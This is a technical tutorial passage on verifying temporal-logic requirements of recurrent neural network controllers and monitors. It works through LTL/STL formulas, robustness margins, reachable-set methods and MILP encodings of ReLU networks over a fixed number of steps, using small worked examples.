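# Verifying temporal-logic properties of recurrent neural networks used in control and monitoring

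## Recurrent networks as controllers and monitors, and what it means to verify them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier inputs in a hidden state, a vector of numbers that it updates at every step. Its output at each step depends on the current input and the hidden state. Engineers use RNNs to steer robots and vehicles, model physical systems from measurements, and monitor sensor signals for faults.

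Verifying such a network means proving that it meets a requirement for every input and starting condition in a stated range. Because the network runs over time, the requirement usually concerns time too. For example, the robot must never touch the obstacle, it must reach the charging station within ten seconds, or the alarm must follow the fault. Temporal logics are formal languages for stating such requirements unambiguously. The most relevant here are linear temporal logic (LTL), which covers sequences of steps, and signal temporal logic (STL), which covers real-valued signals and puts time limits on its operators.

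### Networks in steps and networks in continuous time

The plain discrete-time RNN follows one rule:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state after step $t$, $x_t$ is the input at that step, $W_h$ and $W_x$ are weight matrices, and $b$ is a bias vector. Training determines $W_h$, $W_x$ and $b$. The activation function $\sigma$, commonly tanh or ReLU, acts on each component separately; ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A further linear map turns $h_t$ into the output. The $W_h$ term makes the network recurrent. If $W_h$ were zero, the output would depend only on the current input, as in an ordinary feedforward network.

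LSTM and GRU cells, the two popular refinements, add gates, which are factors between 0 and 1 that the cell recomputes at each step to set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Gates make training on long sequences easier but verification harder, partly because they make the network larger. Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, report that an LSTM has four times as many trainable parameters as a classic RNN with the same number of hidden layers. Verification is also harder because a gate multiplies two varying quantities, and no piecewise-linear function can represent their product exactly.

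In a continuous-time recurrent network (CTRNN) the hidden state follows a differential equation instead:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt} = -\frac{u_i}{\tau_i} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\, f(u_j + \theta_j) + I_i(t)$$

Neuron $i$ has internal state $u_i$, time constant $\tau_i$, and external input $I_i(t)$. The weight of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is $w_{ij}$, the activation function is $f$, and the bias of neuron $j$ is $\theta_j$. (Musau and Johnson print $\theta_i$ inside the sum, but the matrix form they give next implies $\theta_j$.) The first term is a leak. With no other input, $u_i$ decays towards zero, losing about 63% of its value in each interval of length $\tau_i$, so a neuron with a larger time constant retains its state for longer.

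*Liquid Time-constant Networks* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) compares this kind of equation with the neural ODE, in which a neural network supplies the whole right-hand side. A CTRNN without inputs is a neural ODE with a particular form. Neither usually has a closed-form solution, so the computer runs an approximation of the equation in which a numerical solver computes the state in small time steps.

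### Controllers and monitors

A controller operates in a closed loop with a plant, the physical system or environment it acts on. It reads an observation, updates its hidden state and issues an action, which affects the plant and therefore the next observation. A monitor reads a signal and outputs a verdict, such as "fault" or "no fault", but does not affect the plant.

A monitor's inputs come from outside, so the verifier can define the set of possible inputs in advance, for instance as every signal within a small distance of a recorded one. With a controller, the verifier has to compute the possible inputs at step 5 from the network's outputs at steps 1 to 4. Zhang and Xu (2026) make the same distinction between an isolated RNN and a closed-loop RNN system in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*.

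A controller needs memory when the right action depends on what the robot has already done. If the task is "visit region A, then region B", a robot between the two regions should go to A if it has not been there yet and to B if it has, so its position alone does not determine the right action. Liu, Mehdipour and Belta (2020) make this argument in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. For LTL, they note, a standard solution is to translate the formula into an automaton that tracks progress through the task, and give its state to a memoryless controller. STL has no such automaton, so they put the memory in the network.

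Their controller was an LSTM with two layers of 64 units, trained by imitation. An optimiser produced trajectories that satisfied the STL formula, and the network learned to reproduce the optimiser's control at each step. In one task, a robot had to reach region A or B within steps 1 to 10 and region C within steps 11 to 20, while avoiding an obstacle throughout. Generating 500 example trajectories took about two hours, and training took two minutes. The trained network produced a whole trajectory in 0.058 seconds, compared with 12.8 seconds for the optimiser. It succeeded from 99.5% of 1,000 random starts with random extra obstacles. In a second task, which required repeated visits to two regions, it succeeded every time.

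These test results are good, but they are not proofs. The 99.5% means five failures in a thousand. Even the perfect score does not rule out failures, since a controller that fails from 0.3% of starts would still pass 1,000 independent random tests about one time in twenty. The guarantee in the 2020 design came instead from a filter after the network, which changes each action as little as possible to keep the robot inside a safe set. As long as the filter can find such an action, the robot avoids the extra obstacles whatever the network outputs. The filter does not cover the original obstacle, which is part of the formula, so avoiding that obstacle and reaching region C still depend on what the network has learned.

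Training a controller directly on the formula does not guarantee that the controller will satisfy it. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons. Training can stop at a local optimum that violates the formula, and a controller that satisfies the formula from every starting state used in training may fail from a new one.

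Serizawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) give an example of the second reason in *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They computed the best route around an obstacle for a vehicle with different initial headings. The route passes on the right at headings of 0 and 30 degrees, but on the left at 60 degrees. Somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees, the best route jumps from one side to the other, and a network that learns a smooth compromise could steer at the obstacle. To avoid this, they trained four RNN controllers, one per family of routes, and a classifier to choose among them. They tested the result on 200 random cases, which may include few or none near a jump.

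The A-then-B argument also overstates the need for a network with memory. The 2025 work by Liu and colleagues compared a memoryless network with an LSTM on a task where a robot goes out to one region and then back to another. Both satisfied the formula in the trajectories shown, and the LSTM's robot took a shorter way back. But the memoryless network passed its output to a constraint layer that drops the first region's constraint once the robot has been there. The system therefore recorded the visit outside the network, and a verifier would have to include that record in the state.

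### What the verifier computes

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, give a network small enough to check by hand. At every step it reads two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1. Its memory is a single number $z$, which is also its output and starts at 0:

$$y_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad y_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad z_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(y_1 - y_2 + z_{t-1})$$

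The requirement is that $z$ is at most 2 after three steps.

Testing means picking inputs and running the network. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.9 give $y_1 = 0.7$ and $y_2 = 1.1$, so $z = 0$. Other inputs also give 0. After a thousand zeros, one would suspect that the output is always 0, but an untried input could still give a different value.

Verification has to cover them all, so it is natural to work with the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, over all allowed starting states and inputs. Here we can find it with simple algebra. If $x_2 \ge x_1$, then $y_1 - y_2 = -2x_1$; otherwise $y_1 - y_2 = -(x_1 + x_2)$. Neither is ever positive, so $z$ stays at 0. The reachable set is therefore the single point 0 at every step, and the requirement holds with a margin.

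Networks of useful size cannot be verified with a line of algebra, so most methods compute an over-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set and is usually larger. The version that needs the least computation tracks a lower and an upper bound for each number. In the example, $y_1$ lies in [0, 1] and $y_2$ in [0, 2], so their difference lies in [−2, 1] and $z_1$ in [0, 1]. Each of the next two steps can add another 1, which gives [0, 2] and then [0, 3]. The bounds therefore prove that $z \le 2$ after two steps but not after three, when the method has to return "unknown".

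A method is sound if it reports "verified" only when the property holds for the model, and complete if it always reaches a definite verdict on the class of problems it accepts. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete. Hosseini and colleagues also encode the same three steps as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which uses linear constraints and requires some variables to be whole numbers. Here, those variables record whether each ReLU is on or off. For a fixed number of steps, the MILP method is sound and complete, and it proves the property that the interval bounds could not settle. However, its search can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables.

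A result of "unknown" does not mean that the network violates the property, though it is easy to misread it that way. In this example the network behaves correctly, and the result is "unknown" only because the verification method is too imprecise.

### Why memory makes the problem harder

The interval bound on $z$ is loose because it ignores the link between $y_1$ and $y_2$. The value of $y_1$ can reach 1 only when $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, and then $y_2$ is also 1, so the two cancel. In a feedforward network this loosening happens once per layer, but in a recurrent network the inflated bound on $z$ becomes an input to the next step, which inflates it again.

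How fast this goes depends on the recurrent weights. For a single neuron with recurrent weight $w_h$ and input weight $w_x$, the width $d_t$ of the interval obeys

$$d_t \le |w_h|\, d_{t-1} + |w_x|\, d_x$$

where $d_x$ is the width of the input interval; ReLU and tanh never widen an interval. If $|w_h|$ is below 1, the width levels off. At exactly 1 it can grow by a constant amount per step, as in the example. Above 1 it can grow geometrically, and a weight of 1.5 can stretch an initial uncertainty more than fiftyfold in ten steps. (A tanh neuron caps the width at 2, but by then the bound covers everything the neuron can output.)

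Some of this width reflects the range of values the network can actually produce. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) work through a one-neuron ReLU network with all weights equal to 1 and inputs in [0, 2] at the first step and [1, 3] at the second. The interval after two steps is [1, 5], and the network can reach every value in it. A wide enclosure may result from a crude method or a sensitive network, and the width alone is not enough to tell which.

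The other difficulty is that the verifier must track the network's hidden state together with the plant's state, because in a closed loop the plant's next state depends on the action, and the action depends on the hidden state. The robot in the 2020 study has three state variables (two coordinates and a heading). Its controller has two LSTM layers, each with two vectors of 64 numbers, which add 256 dimensions. The joint state therefore has 259 dimensions, even though the formula involves only the robot's position.

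Bounding the plant's state and the network's memory separately is not enough either, because it admits pairs that never occur together, such as a robot at its starting point with a memory that already records a visit to A. Zhang and Xu's method therefore keeps explicit sets of pairs, linking each layer's memory from the previous step to the values that arrive from the layer below.

An experiment by Marzari and Marchesini shows roughly how much unreachable hidden states can distort a result. They trained a small GRU controller to cross a four-by-four grid and measured how often it would choose an action that leads to a collision. The rate was 23.87% over hidden states drawn uniformly from the whole range, but 1.44% over hidden states that actual histories can produce. This comparison is based on sampling, and a good enclosure is tighter than the full range, but any enclosure that includes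 unreachable states can raise the same false alarms.

### The choices, in order

Verification starts with stating the requirement, because the proof will cover only that requirement. "Never hit the extra obstacles" and "reach region C in time" are separate requirements, and a system can have a guarantee for one but only test results for the other, as the safety filter above shows.

A guarantee also depends on the time model. One that holds in continuous time may not hold on a computer that updates the control every tenth of a second. In 2025 experiments by Liu and colleagues, a baseline that used the same continuous-time constraints without learning missed its second region, which they attribute to what happens between updates.

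Whether verification is decidable can depend on the time horizon. For systems that can be described by linear constraints with binary (on-off) variables, Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide whether the system meets any given LTL requirement over a fixed number of steps. They also prove that no algorithm can do this in general over an unbounded horizon, although some methods succeed on particular cases. If only the first twenty steps matter, it is therefore better to verify the requirement over just those steps.

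The kind of guarantee depends on how much of the computing budget remains. An exact method gives a definite answer but may never finish. An enclosure method finishes sooner but may return "unknown", while sampling gives a probability with an error bound.

The last choice is which system the proof should cover, and it is easy to make without noticing. Zhang and Xu start every hidden state at zero and use a second RNN to model the plant. Both decisions are reasonable, but a controller that goes straight from one mission into the next does not start the next one from zero, and a network fitted to a vehicle's data only approximates the vehicle. A proof about the model therefore needs separate evidence before it applies to the real system.

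## Stating the requirement in temporal logic

"Keep the pole upright" is too vague for a program to check. It doesn't specify how far the pole may lean, how long it must stay within that limit, or which starting positions count. A temporal-logic formula specifies the first two. Someone must specify the starting positions separately, because a formula describes a single run of the system and doesn't determine which runs the proof should cover.

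### From plain requirements to formulas

The smallest formulas, called atoms, describe a single moment. In the version of LTL that Hosseini and colleagues use, an atom is a linear inequality on the plant's state, such as $\theta \le 0.1$ or $2x_1 - x_2 \le 3$. "And", "or" and "not" combine atoms, and four operators place them in time:

| Formula | Holds at step $t$ when |
|---|---|
| $X\varphi$ (next) | $\varphi$ holds at step $t+1$ |
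| $F\varphi$ (eventually) | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ or at some later step |
| $G\varphi$ (always) | $\varphi$ holds at step $t$ and at every later step |
| $\varphi\, U \psi$ (until) | $\psi$ holds at step $t$ or later, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $t$ until just before then |

Many papers print $X$, $F$ and $G$ as ○, ◇ and □.

STL adds a time interval to the operators. $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ holds at time $t$ if $\varphi$ holds at some time between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ holds if $\varphi$ holds throughout that interval. For a sampled system, the interval is measured in steps, so $F_{[0,2]}\varphi$ is shorthand for "$\varphi$ now, or after one step, or after two". In continuous time, it is measured in seconds, and the formula also covers the moments between samples.

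Definitions of "until" differ on whether the first condition must still hold at the moment the second becomes true, and this can change a verdict. Consider "the gripper stays closed until it is open". *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties* (Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) requires the first condition up to, but not including, that moment, so a gripper that opens satisfies the formula. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) requires the first condition at that moment too. A gripper cannot be closed and open at once, so under this definition the formula is never true.

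The upright pole becomes

$$G(-\varepsilon \le \theta \le \varepsilon)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from the vertical. It takes two inequalities, and it is easy to write only one. Hosseini and colleagues print the angle condition for their cart-pole as $\theta \le \varepsilon$, which a pole that has fallen the other way would satisfy. (They also give the vertical as $\theta = \pi/2$, which lies outside the range they state for the angle.) Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, check that a pendulum has not tipped more than $\varepsilon$ to the left after $n$ steps. Their pendulum starts upright or leaning to the right, with any initial velocity also to the right. If it simply fell over to the right, it would pass.

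"Reach the target within $k$ steps" becomes $F_{[0,k]}(x \in T)$, where $T$ is the target region. A robot that drives through the target and out the other side satisfies this formula. If it has to stay there, the formula is $F_{[0,k]}\,G(x \in T)$, or $F_{[0,k]}\,G_{[0,m]}(x \in T)$ if staying for $m$ further steps is enough. The bounded version is often more practical because no algorithm can decide unbounded formulas in general.

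The order of the operators matters. $G\,F(x \in T)$ means that the robot keeps returning to the target but may leave each time. Hosseini and colleagues test both patterns on an agent that has to cover a landmark, bounding every operator by the same number of steps $t$. The paper reports that $F_{[0,t]}G_{[0,t]}$ holds and $G_{[0,t]}F_{[0,t]}$ does not, which is impossible because the first formula implies the second. If the agent arrives by step $t$ and stays for $t$ more steps, it is at the landmark at step $t$, which is at most $t$ steps after each of the steps 0 to $t$. The most likely explanation is that the paper swaps the two labels somewhere, in which case the agent returns to a landmark but does not stay.

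### The robustness margin

A yes-or-no answer hides how close the call was. The robustness margin replaces it with a signed number, positive if the signal satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. For an atom of the form $\mu(x) \ge 0$, the margin at step $k$ is the value $\mu(x_k)$. The rest follows by recursion:

- "$\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$" takes the smaller of the two margins, and "$\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$" the larger.
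- $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ takes the smallest margin of $\varphi$ over steps $k+a$ to $k+b$.
- $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ takes the largest margin over the same steps.

Suppose a robot's distance $d$ from an obstacle at five successive samples is 3, 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the formula is $F_{[0,2]}\,G_{[0,2]}(d \ge 1.5)$. The formula requires the distance to be at least 1.5 for three consecutive samples, starting no more than two steps after the first sample.

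| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Margin of the atom, $d - 1.5$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Margin of $G_{[0,2]}$ from this step | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | | |

The outer $F$ takes the largest number in the last row, so the margin is 0.5, which comes from the stretch starting at the third sample. The formula would still hold if every distance shrank by less than 0.5. With the operators swapped, $G_{[0,2]}\,F_{[0,2]}(d \ge 1.5)$, the same signal has a margin of 1.5, because each stretch needs only one sample that satisfies $d \ge 1.5$.

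The margin depends on how the atoms are written. Replacing $d \ge 1.5$ with the equivalent $2d \ge 3$ doubles it. If one atom is in metres and another in radians, the minimum compares quantities in different units, so it helps to scale the atoms first. Whether a given margin is large enough for the real system depends on how much the model differs from that system.

### From one path to a set of paths

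A system satisfies a formula if every path from every allowed start satisfies it. The definition is simple, but it invites a mistake. Consider a system with just two paths, P and Q, and the goal $x \ge 3$:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path P | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Path Q | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Reachable set | {0} | {2, 4} | {2, 4} | {1} |

Both paths reach the goal, so the system satisfies $F_{[0,3]}(x \ge 3)$ with a margin of 1 on each path, even though both then leave the goal. But a verifier that looks for a single step at which the whole reachable set is inside the goal finds none. Let A be "at the goal at step 1" and B be "at the goal at step 2". Every path satisfies A or B, but A fails on Q and B fails on P, so neither holds on all paths.

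The sets in the table are already exact, so a finer computation would not help. They don't show which states at one step lead to which states at the next. The sets alone would also allow the path 0, 2, 2, 1, which never reaches the goal. Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues point out in *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that even an exact sequence of reachable sets can allow such additional paths.

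This mistake makes a proof fail when it should have succeeded, but other mistakes can produce a false proof. Showing that the reachable set touches the goal at some step is not enough, because it proves only that some path gets there. Inferring "not A" from the failure of A is also unsound. The system satisfies neither A nor "not A", because Q violates A and P violates "not A".

The proof by Hosseini and colleagues that bounded LTL is decidable overlooks this point and treats "or" and "not" as if checking the parts separately were enough to decide the whole formula. The theorem is still true, because a verifier can put the entire formula into one query about a single path, and implementations should do so.

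### Constraints that follow individual paths

The most direct way to keep the steps linked is to give a solver a variable for each state component at each step, constraints that tie each step to the next, and the negation of the formula. The solver then searches for a path that fits them all. If none exists, the system satisfies the formula. In the example, the negation is "$x < 3$ at steps 0, 1, 2 and 3", and neither P nor Q fits.

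Akintunde and colleagues check "until" formulas step by step, carrying forward only the paths that have not yet reached the goal. In the example, P drops out after step 1 and Q after step 2, so no paths remain and the formula holds. Their language covers only bounded formulas without nested temporal operators, so it cannot express "reach the target and stay there". Hosseini and colleagues later allowed nesting.

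This approach is exact if the system can be written as linear constraints with binary variables, as a ReLU network with a piecewise-linear plant can. A tanh network or an LSTM has to be approximated first. Each extra step adds another copy of the variables, so the problem grows with the number of steps.

POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic* describes a similar reduction for continuous time, from checking an STL formula with a required margin to deciding whether a first-order logic formula has a solution.

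### A ReLU network that computes the margin

The margin consists of nothing but minima and maxima, and a ReLU can compute both:

$$\min(a,b) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \qquad \max(a,b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$$

If $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 1, the first formula gives $3 - 2 = 1$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 3, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is again 1. The distance example needs two comparisons for each of its three stretches and two more for the outer maximum, so computing its margin takes eight ReLUs.

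Hashemi and colleagues build such a network for any bounded STL formula with linear atoms, using an equivalent identity with four ReLUs per comparison. Arranging the comparisons as a tree makes the network's depth grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. The formula fixes all the weights, so the network needs no training.

They place this network after one that computes the path using one copy of the controller and the plant model per step. The combined network takes a starting state and outputs the margin. Verification then means showing that the output is positive for every starting state, which is a standard problem for feedforward networks. Their controllers have no memory, but the construction could carry a hidden state from copy to copy just as it carries the plant's state.

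One formula requires a system to reach a region between steps 75 and 100 while avoiding two others. The part of the network that computes the path has 900 layers, and the part that computes the margin by which the path satisfies the formula has 15. An exact method took 1,167 seconds to find that the margin lies between 0.0150 and 0.0161, which proves the formula. An approximate method took 35 seconds but returned a range from −0.0319 to 0.0256. Because this range includes both positive and negative numbers, the result is "unknown", although the paper's results table has "No" in its "Verified?" column.

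The approximation is sometimes tighter. For a cruise controller with a linear plant model, it gave nearly the same range as the exact method and took 5.5 seconds instead of 139 seconds.

The exact method works only if every part is ReLU or linear. For tanh networks, Hashemi and colleagues bound how fast the margin can change as the starting state changes. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and is at least $m$ at every corner of a small box, it is positive throughout the box as long as the box's diagonal is shorter than $m/L$. If the diagonal is too long, the method splits the box. In a small two-dimensional example, it verified none of the four initial squares, eight of the sixteen smaller ones, and the rest after one more split, taking 90 seconds in total. For plants described by general nonlinear differential equations, their bounds $L$ were too loose to give a conclusive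 result.

All of this covers only the sampled steps. A path that clips an obstacle between two samples can still have a positive margin.

### Formulas evaluated on reachable sets

Many tools already compute reachable sets, for points in time and for the intervals between them. Roehm and colleagues introduced reachset temporal logic (RTL) in 2016 to use these sets directly. Its basic statement is $A\varrho$, which means that every state in the current reachable set satisfies $\varrho$. "Eventually $A\varrho$" therefore means that all paths satisfy $\varrho$ at one common time, which is the test that failed for P and Q.

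Converting STL into RTL requires care with "or". At step 1 of the example, every state in the set {2, 4} satisfies "$x \le 3$ or $x \ge 3$", but neither half holds for the whole set. When the two halves refer to the same time, the conversion has to keep them together under one $A$. It therefore first rewrites the formula as groups joined by "and", with the parts inside each group joined by "or", and then collects the parts of each group that refer to the same time.

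Roehm and colleagues prove that separating the halves loses nothing when they concern different times. But this guarantee is relative to the sets, under which the path 0, 2, 2, 1 counts as possible, and the formula is false for that path. The conversion also needs time intervals that fit a fixed time step. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020), which uses RTL to design controllers, makes the same assumption.

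Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, represent each reachable set of a linear system so that every state in it can be traced back to the starting state and inputs that produce it. For each part of the formula, they record which starting states and inputs might violate it. An "or" fails only for those that violate both halves, so the method intersects the two recorded sets. For an "and", it takes their union. In the example, only Q might violate A and only P might violate B, so the intersection is empty and the formula is proved.

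One of their test cases is a mobile robot that has to visit a region within four seconds, visit a second region exactly six seconds later, and avoid a third throughout. The first region never contains the whole reachable set, so plain RTL fails no matter how small the time step is. The new method proved the formula in 2.89 seconds. It also handled a heat model with 1,000 states, where the requirement was that a temperature stays above 0.07 from time 3 to 4 or falls below it at some time from 4 to 6. Neither condition holds for all starting points, but every starting point that violates the first satisfies the second, and the proof took 53 seconds. On a much simpler system, the new method took 0.25 seconds, while a solver-based tool took 1,462 seconds.

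These systems are linear, but a loop with a neural controller is nonlinear. Kochdumper and Bak expect their approach to extend to nonlinear systems. The sets would then have curved boundaries, however, which makes it much harder to check for empty sets and counterexamples.

In 2024, Lercher and Althoff's *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems* took a different approach to nonlinear systems by evaluating the formula while the reachable set was still being computed. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, since a set may contain both good and bad states, or the tool may not have computed it yet. In the introductory example, $x$ starts between −0.5 and 0.5, grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1, and must exceed 1 at some time in the first five seconds. After one second the verdict is still open, but after 1.8 seconds the whole set is above 1,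 so the computation can stop.

Besset and colleagues then trace an undetermined verdict to the sets that cause it, and use smaller time steps to recompute only those sets. In a test on a nonlinear oscillator, they evaluated a formula from every start time between 0 and 7 seconds. Refinement reduced the total span of start times with an undetermined verdict from 4.5 seconds to 0.5. At one of the hardest start times, the method took 0.7 seconds to run, compared with 3.5 seconds using small steps everywhere.

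Neither method would resolve the case of P and Q. A and B are both undetermined, so "A or B" is undetermined too, and smaller time steps cannot separate two paths that share a set. The remedy is to split the starting set, or whatever else distinguishes the paths, and check each part separately.

### Horizon, atoms and starting set

The horizon of a formula is the length of path needed to evaluate it in full. The upper bounds of nested intervals add up, so $F_{[0,20]}\,G_{[0,10]}$ needs 30 steps after the first. Besset and colleagues' formula has a horizon of 3 seconds, so they could evaluate it only up to 7 seconds into a 10-second simulation. A condition at a single step is a much weaker requirement than one over an interval. Hosseini and colleagues check that a lunar lander's tilt is small after exactly $t$ steps, so a proof for $t = 10$ does not rule out a large tilt at step 9.

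Stating the requirement also involves choosing between sampled and continuous time. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roop, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a restricted form of STL for signals sampled at fixed steps, and verification is decidable for this form.

Atoms usually refer to the plant alone, as in the work of Hosseini and colleagues, but the set of initial states must also include the network's initial hidden states. A badly chosen initial set can make a formula pointless. For example, if the plant always starts inside the target, any controller satisfies "reach the target within $k$ steps", even one that makes the plant leave immediately.

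Formulas of the form "if this happens, then that must follow" are especially prone to this, because they hold automatically when the first part never happens. The cruise-control formula of Hashemi and colleagues seems to be an example. It requires that whenever the gap to the car in front falls below a safe distance, the controller restores it within three steps. In the starting set, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres and the safe distance is about 52. The proved margin never drops below 15.9. If the gap had ever become unsafe, the controller would have had to widen it from below the safe distance to almost 16 metres beyond the recovery distance within 0.3 seconds. The proof is correct, but it apparently does not show whether the controller can restore a lost gap.

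The verifier can check whether the first part of the formula can ever be true. If it proves that the gap always stays safe, that result is useful, and the formula should state it directly. To test recovery, the starting set has to include states in which the cars are already too close.

Another check is to shift one of the formula's time windows slightly and see whether the verdict changes. Hashemi and colleagues did this with a system that has to visit four regions in turn. The formula held, with a lowest margin of 0.1032, when the last visit was due eight or nine steps after the third. When the last visit was due nine or ten steps after the third, the lowest margin fell to −0.3271 and the verifier rejected the formula.

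## Checking a controller over a fixed number of steps

For a ReLU network with a piecewise-linear plant, a MILP solver can decide exactly whether a requirement holds over a fixed number of steps. To set up the problem, one unrolls the network over those steps, encodes each ReLU, and adds the plant's equations and the negated requirement before running the solver.

### The method on a small example

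Suppose a cart starts at a position $p_0$ between 0 and 1. Its controller has a single hidden neuron $h$, initially 0, and at each step it pushes the cart to the left by the neuron's value:

$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_t + 0.5\,h_{t-1} - 0.5), \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t - h_t$$

The cart must not overshoot, so the requirement is $p_2 \ge -0.1$.

Unrolling makes one copy of the network per step and feeds the hidden state of each copy into the next. With the plant's equations in between, two steps look like this:

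$$h_0 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_0 - 0.5), \quad p_1 = p_0 - h_0, \quad h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 + 0.5\,h_0 - 0.5), \quad p_2 = p_1 - h_1$$

The loop has gone, and only the two ReLUs are not yet linear. (If wind could also move the cart, each step would get one more variable with its own range. A nonlinear plant needs a piecewise-linear model in its place.)

To encode a ReLU, the verifier needs a lower bound $l < 0$ and an upper bound $u > 0$ on its input $x$. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) then replaces $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with four inequalities and one binary variable $a$:

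$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a), \qquad y \le u\,a$$

If $a = 0$, the second and fourth inequalities force $y = 0$, and the first then requires $x \le 0$. If $a = 1$, the first and third force $y = x$, and the second then requires $x \ge 0$. The value of $a$ therefore selects one of the ReLU's two straight pieces. For $h_0$, the input is $p_0 - 0.5$, so $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$.

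An implementation should use these four inequalities rather than the version in a footnote by Hosseini and colleagues, which defines the ReLU by $y \ge x$, $y \ge 0$ and $y = \delta x$. The last condition is not linear because it multiplies two variables.

A violation would be a path with $p_2 < -0.1$. MILP solvers do not accept strict inequalities, so it is easier to minimise $p_2$ and compare the result with $-0.1$. Here the minimum is 0, which the cart reaches when it starts at 0 and the controller never pushes, so the requirement holds with a margin of 0.1. If the minimum had been below $-0.1$, the solver would have returned the path that attains it, including the starting position, hidden states and actions. That path would be a counterexample that one could replay on the real network.

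Interval bounds cannot show whether the controller meets this requirement. They put $p_2$ between $-1.25$ and 1 because they allow the largest push at every position, even though the controller pushes hard only if the cart is far to the right.

### How the bounds affect the search

Trying both values of every binary variable would mean solving $2^n$ linear programs for $n$ ReLUs. Solvers avoid most of these by branch and bound. They first let each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a single linear program. For a single ReLU, this relaxation replaces its bent graph with a triangle whose third side joins the graph's end points. If the relaxed problem contains no violation, the search is over. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary variable to 0 and to 1 in turn and solves the two smaller problems.

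In the cart example, interval bounds put the input of the second ReLU between $-1$ and 0.75. With those bounds, the relaxed minimum of $p_2$ is $-0.214$, so the solver has to branch on that ReLU. It finds that $p_2$ is at least 0 when the ReLU is off and at least 0.25 when it is on. Deciding the property therefore takes three linear programs, one for the relaxation and one for each branch.

The input's true range is $-0.5$ to 0.25. With these tighter bounds the triangle is smaller, the relaxed minimum rises to 0, and the first linear program is enough. Finding the bounds takes two more linear programs, so tightening saves no work in an example this small, but in a large network one tight bound can eliminate thousands of branches. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) gives this as the general reason to tighten bounds before solving.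 As long as the bounds are valid, loose ones slow an exact method down but don't make its result wrong.

Many papers use a simpler encoding with one constant, $M = \max(-l, u)$, in place of both $-l$ and $u$. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) calls this "fundamentally the same encoding" with slightly worse bounds, but for lopsided ranges they are more than slightly worse. If the input lies between $-1$ and 9, the relaxed output at $x = 0$, where the correct output is 0, can reach 0.9 with separate bounds and 4.5 with the single constant.

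If the bounds show that a ReLU's input is never negative, the output equals the input, and if the input is never positive, the output is 0. Only a ReLU whose input can take either sign is undetermined and needs a binary variable. *SART* (2026), which is about reducing the number of binary variables, uses the same classification. The number of undetermined ReLUs predicts the difficulty of a check much better than the size of the network does.

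### RNSVerify

In 2019, Akintunde and colleagues implemented the exact method in a tool called RNSVerify. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks.

RNSVerify turns the RNN into an equivalent feedforward network. The feedforward network takes all its inputs at the beginning, so it has to hold the later ones until their step comes. The "Input on Start" method multiplies every input by the input weights in the first layer and holds the results, while "Input on Demand" holds the raw inputs and multiplies each one at its step. The controller in the experiment has two inputs per step and 16 hidden units, so holding one step's input takes 16 numbers with Input on Start and two with Input on Demand.

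The waiting values must bypass the ReLUs, which would otherwise change negative values to 0. The printed construction specifies only the weights and omits this bypass.

The two unrollings give the same answers but produce problems of different sizes. Both need 273 variables for one step. For eight steps, Input on Start needs 11,130 variables and 13,881 constraints, while Input on Demand needs 4,970 variables and 6,181 constraints. Both methods' published variable counts fit a cubic curve exactly. If the pattern continued to 20 steps, Input on Start would need about 115,000 variables and Input on Demand about 33,500.

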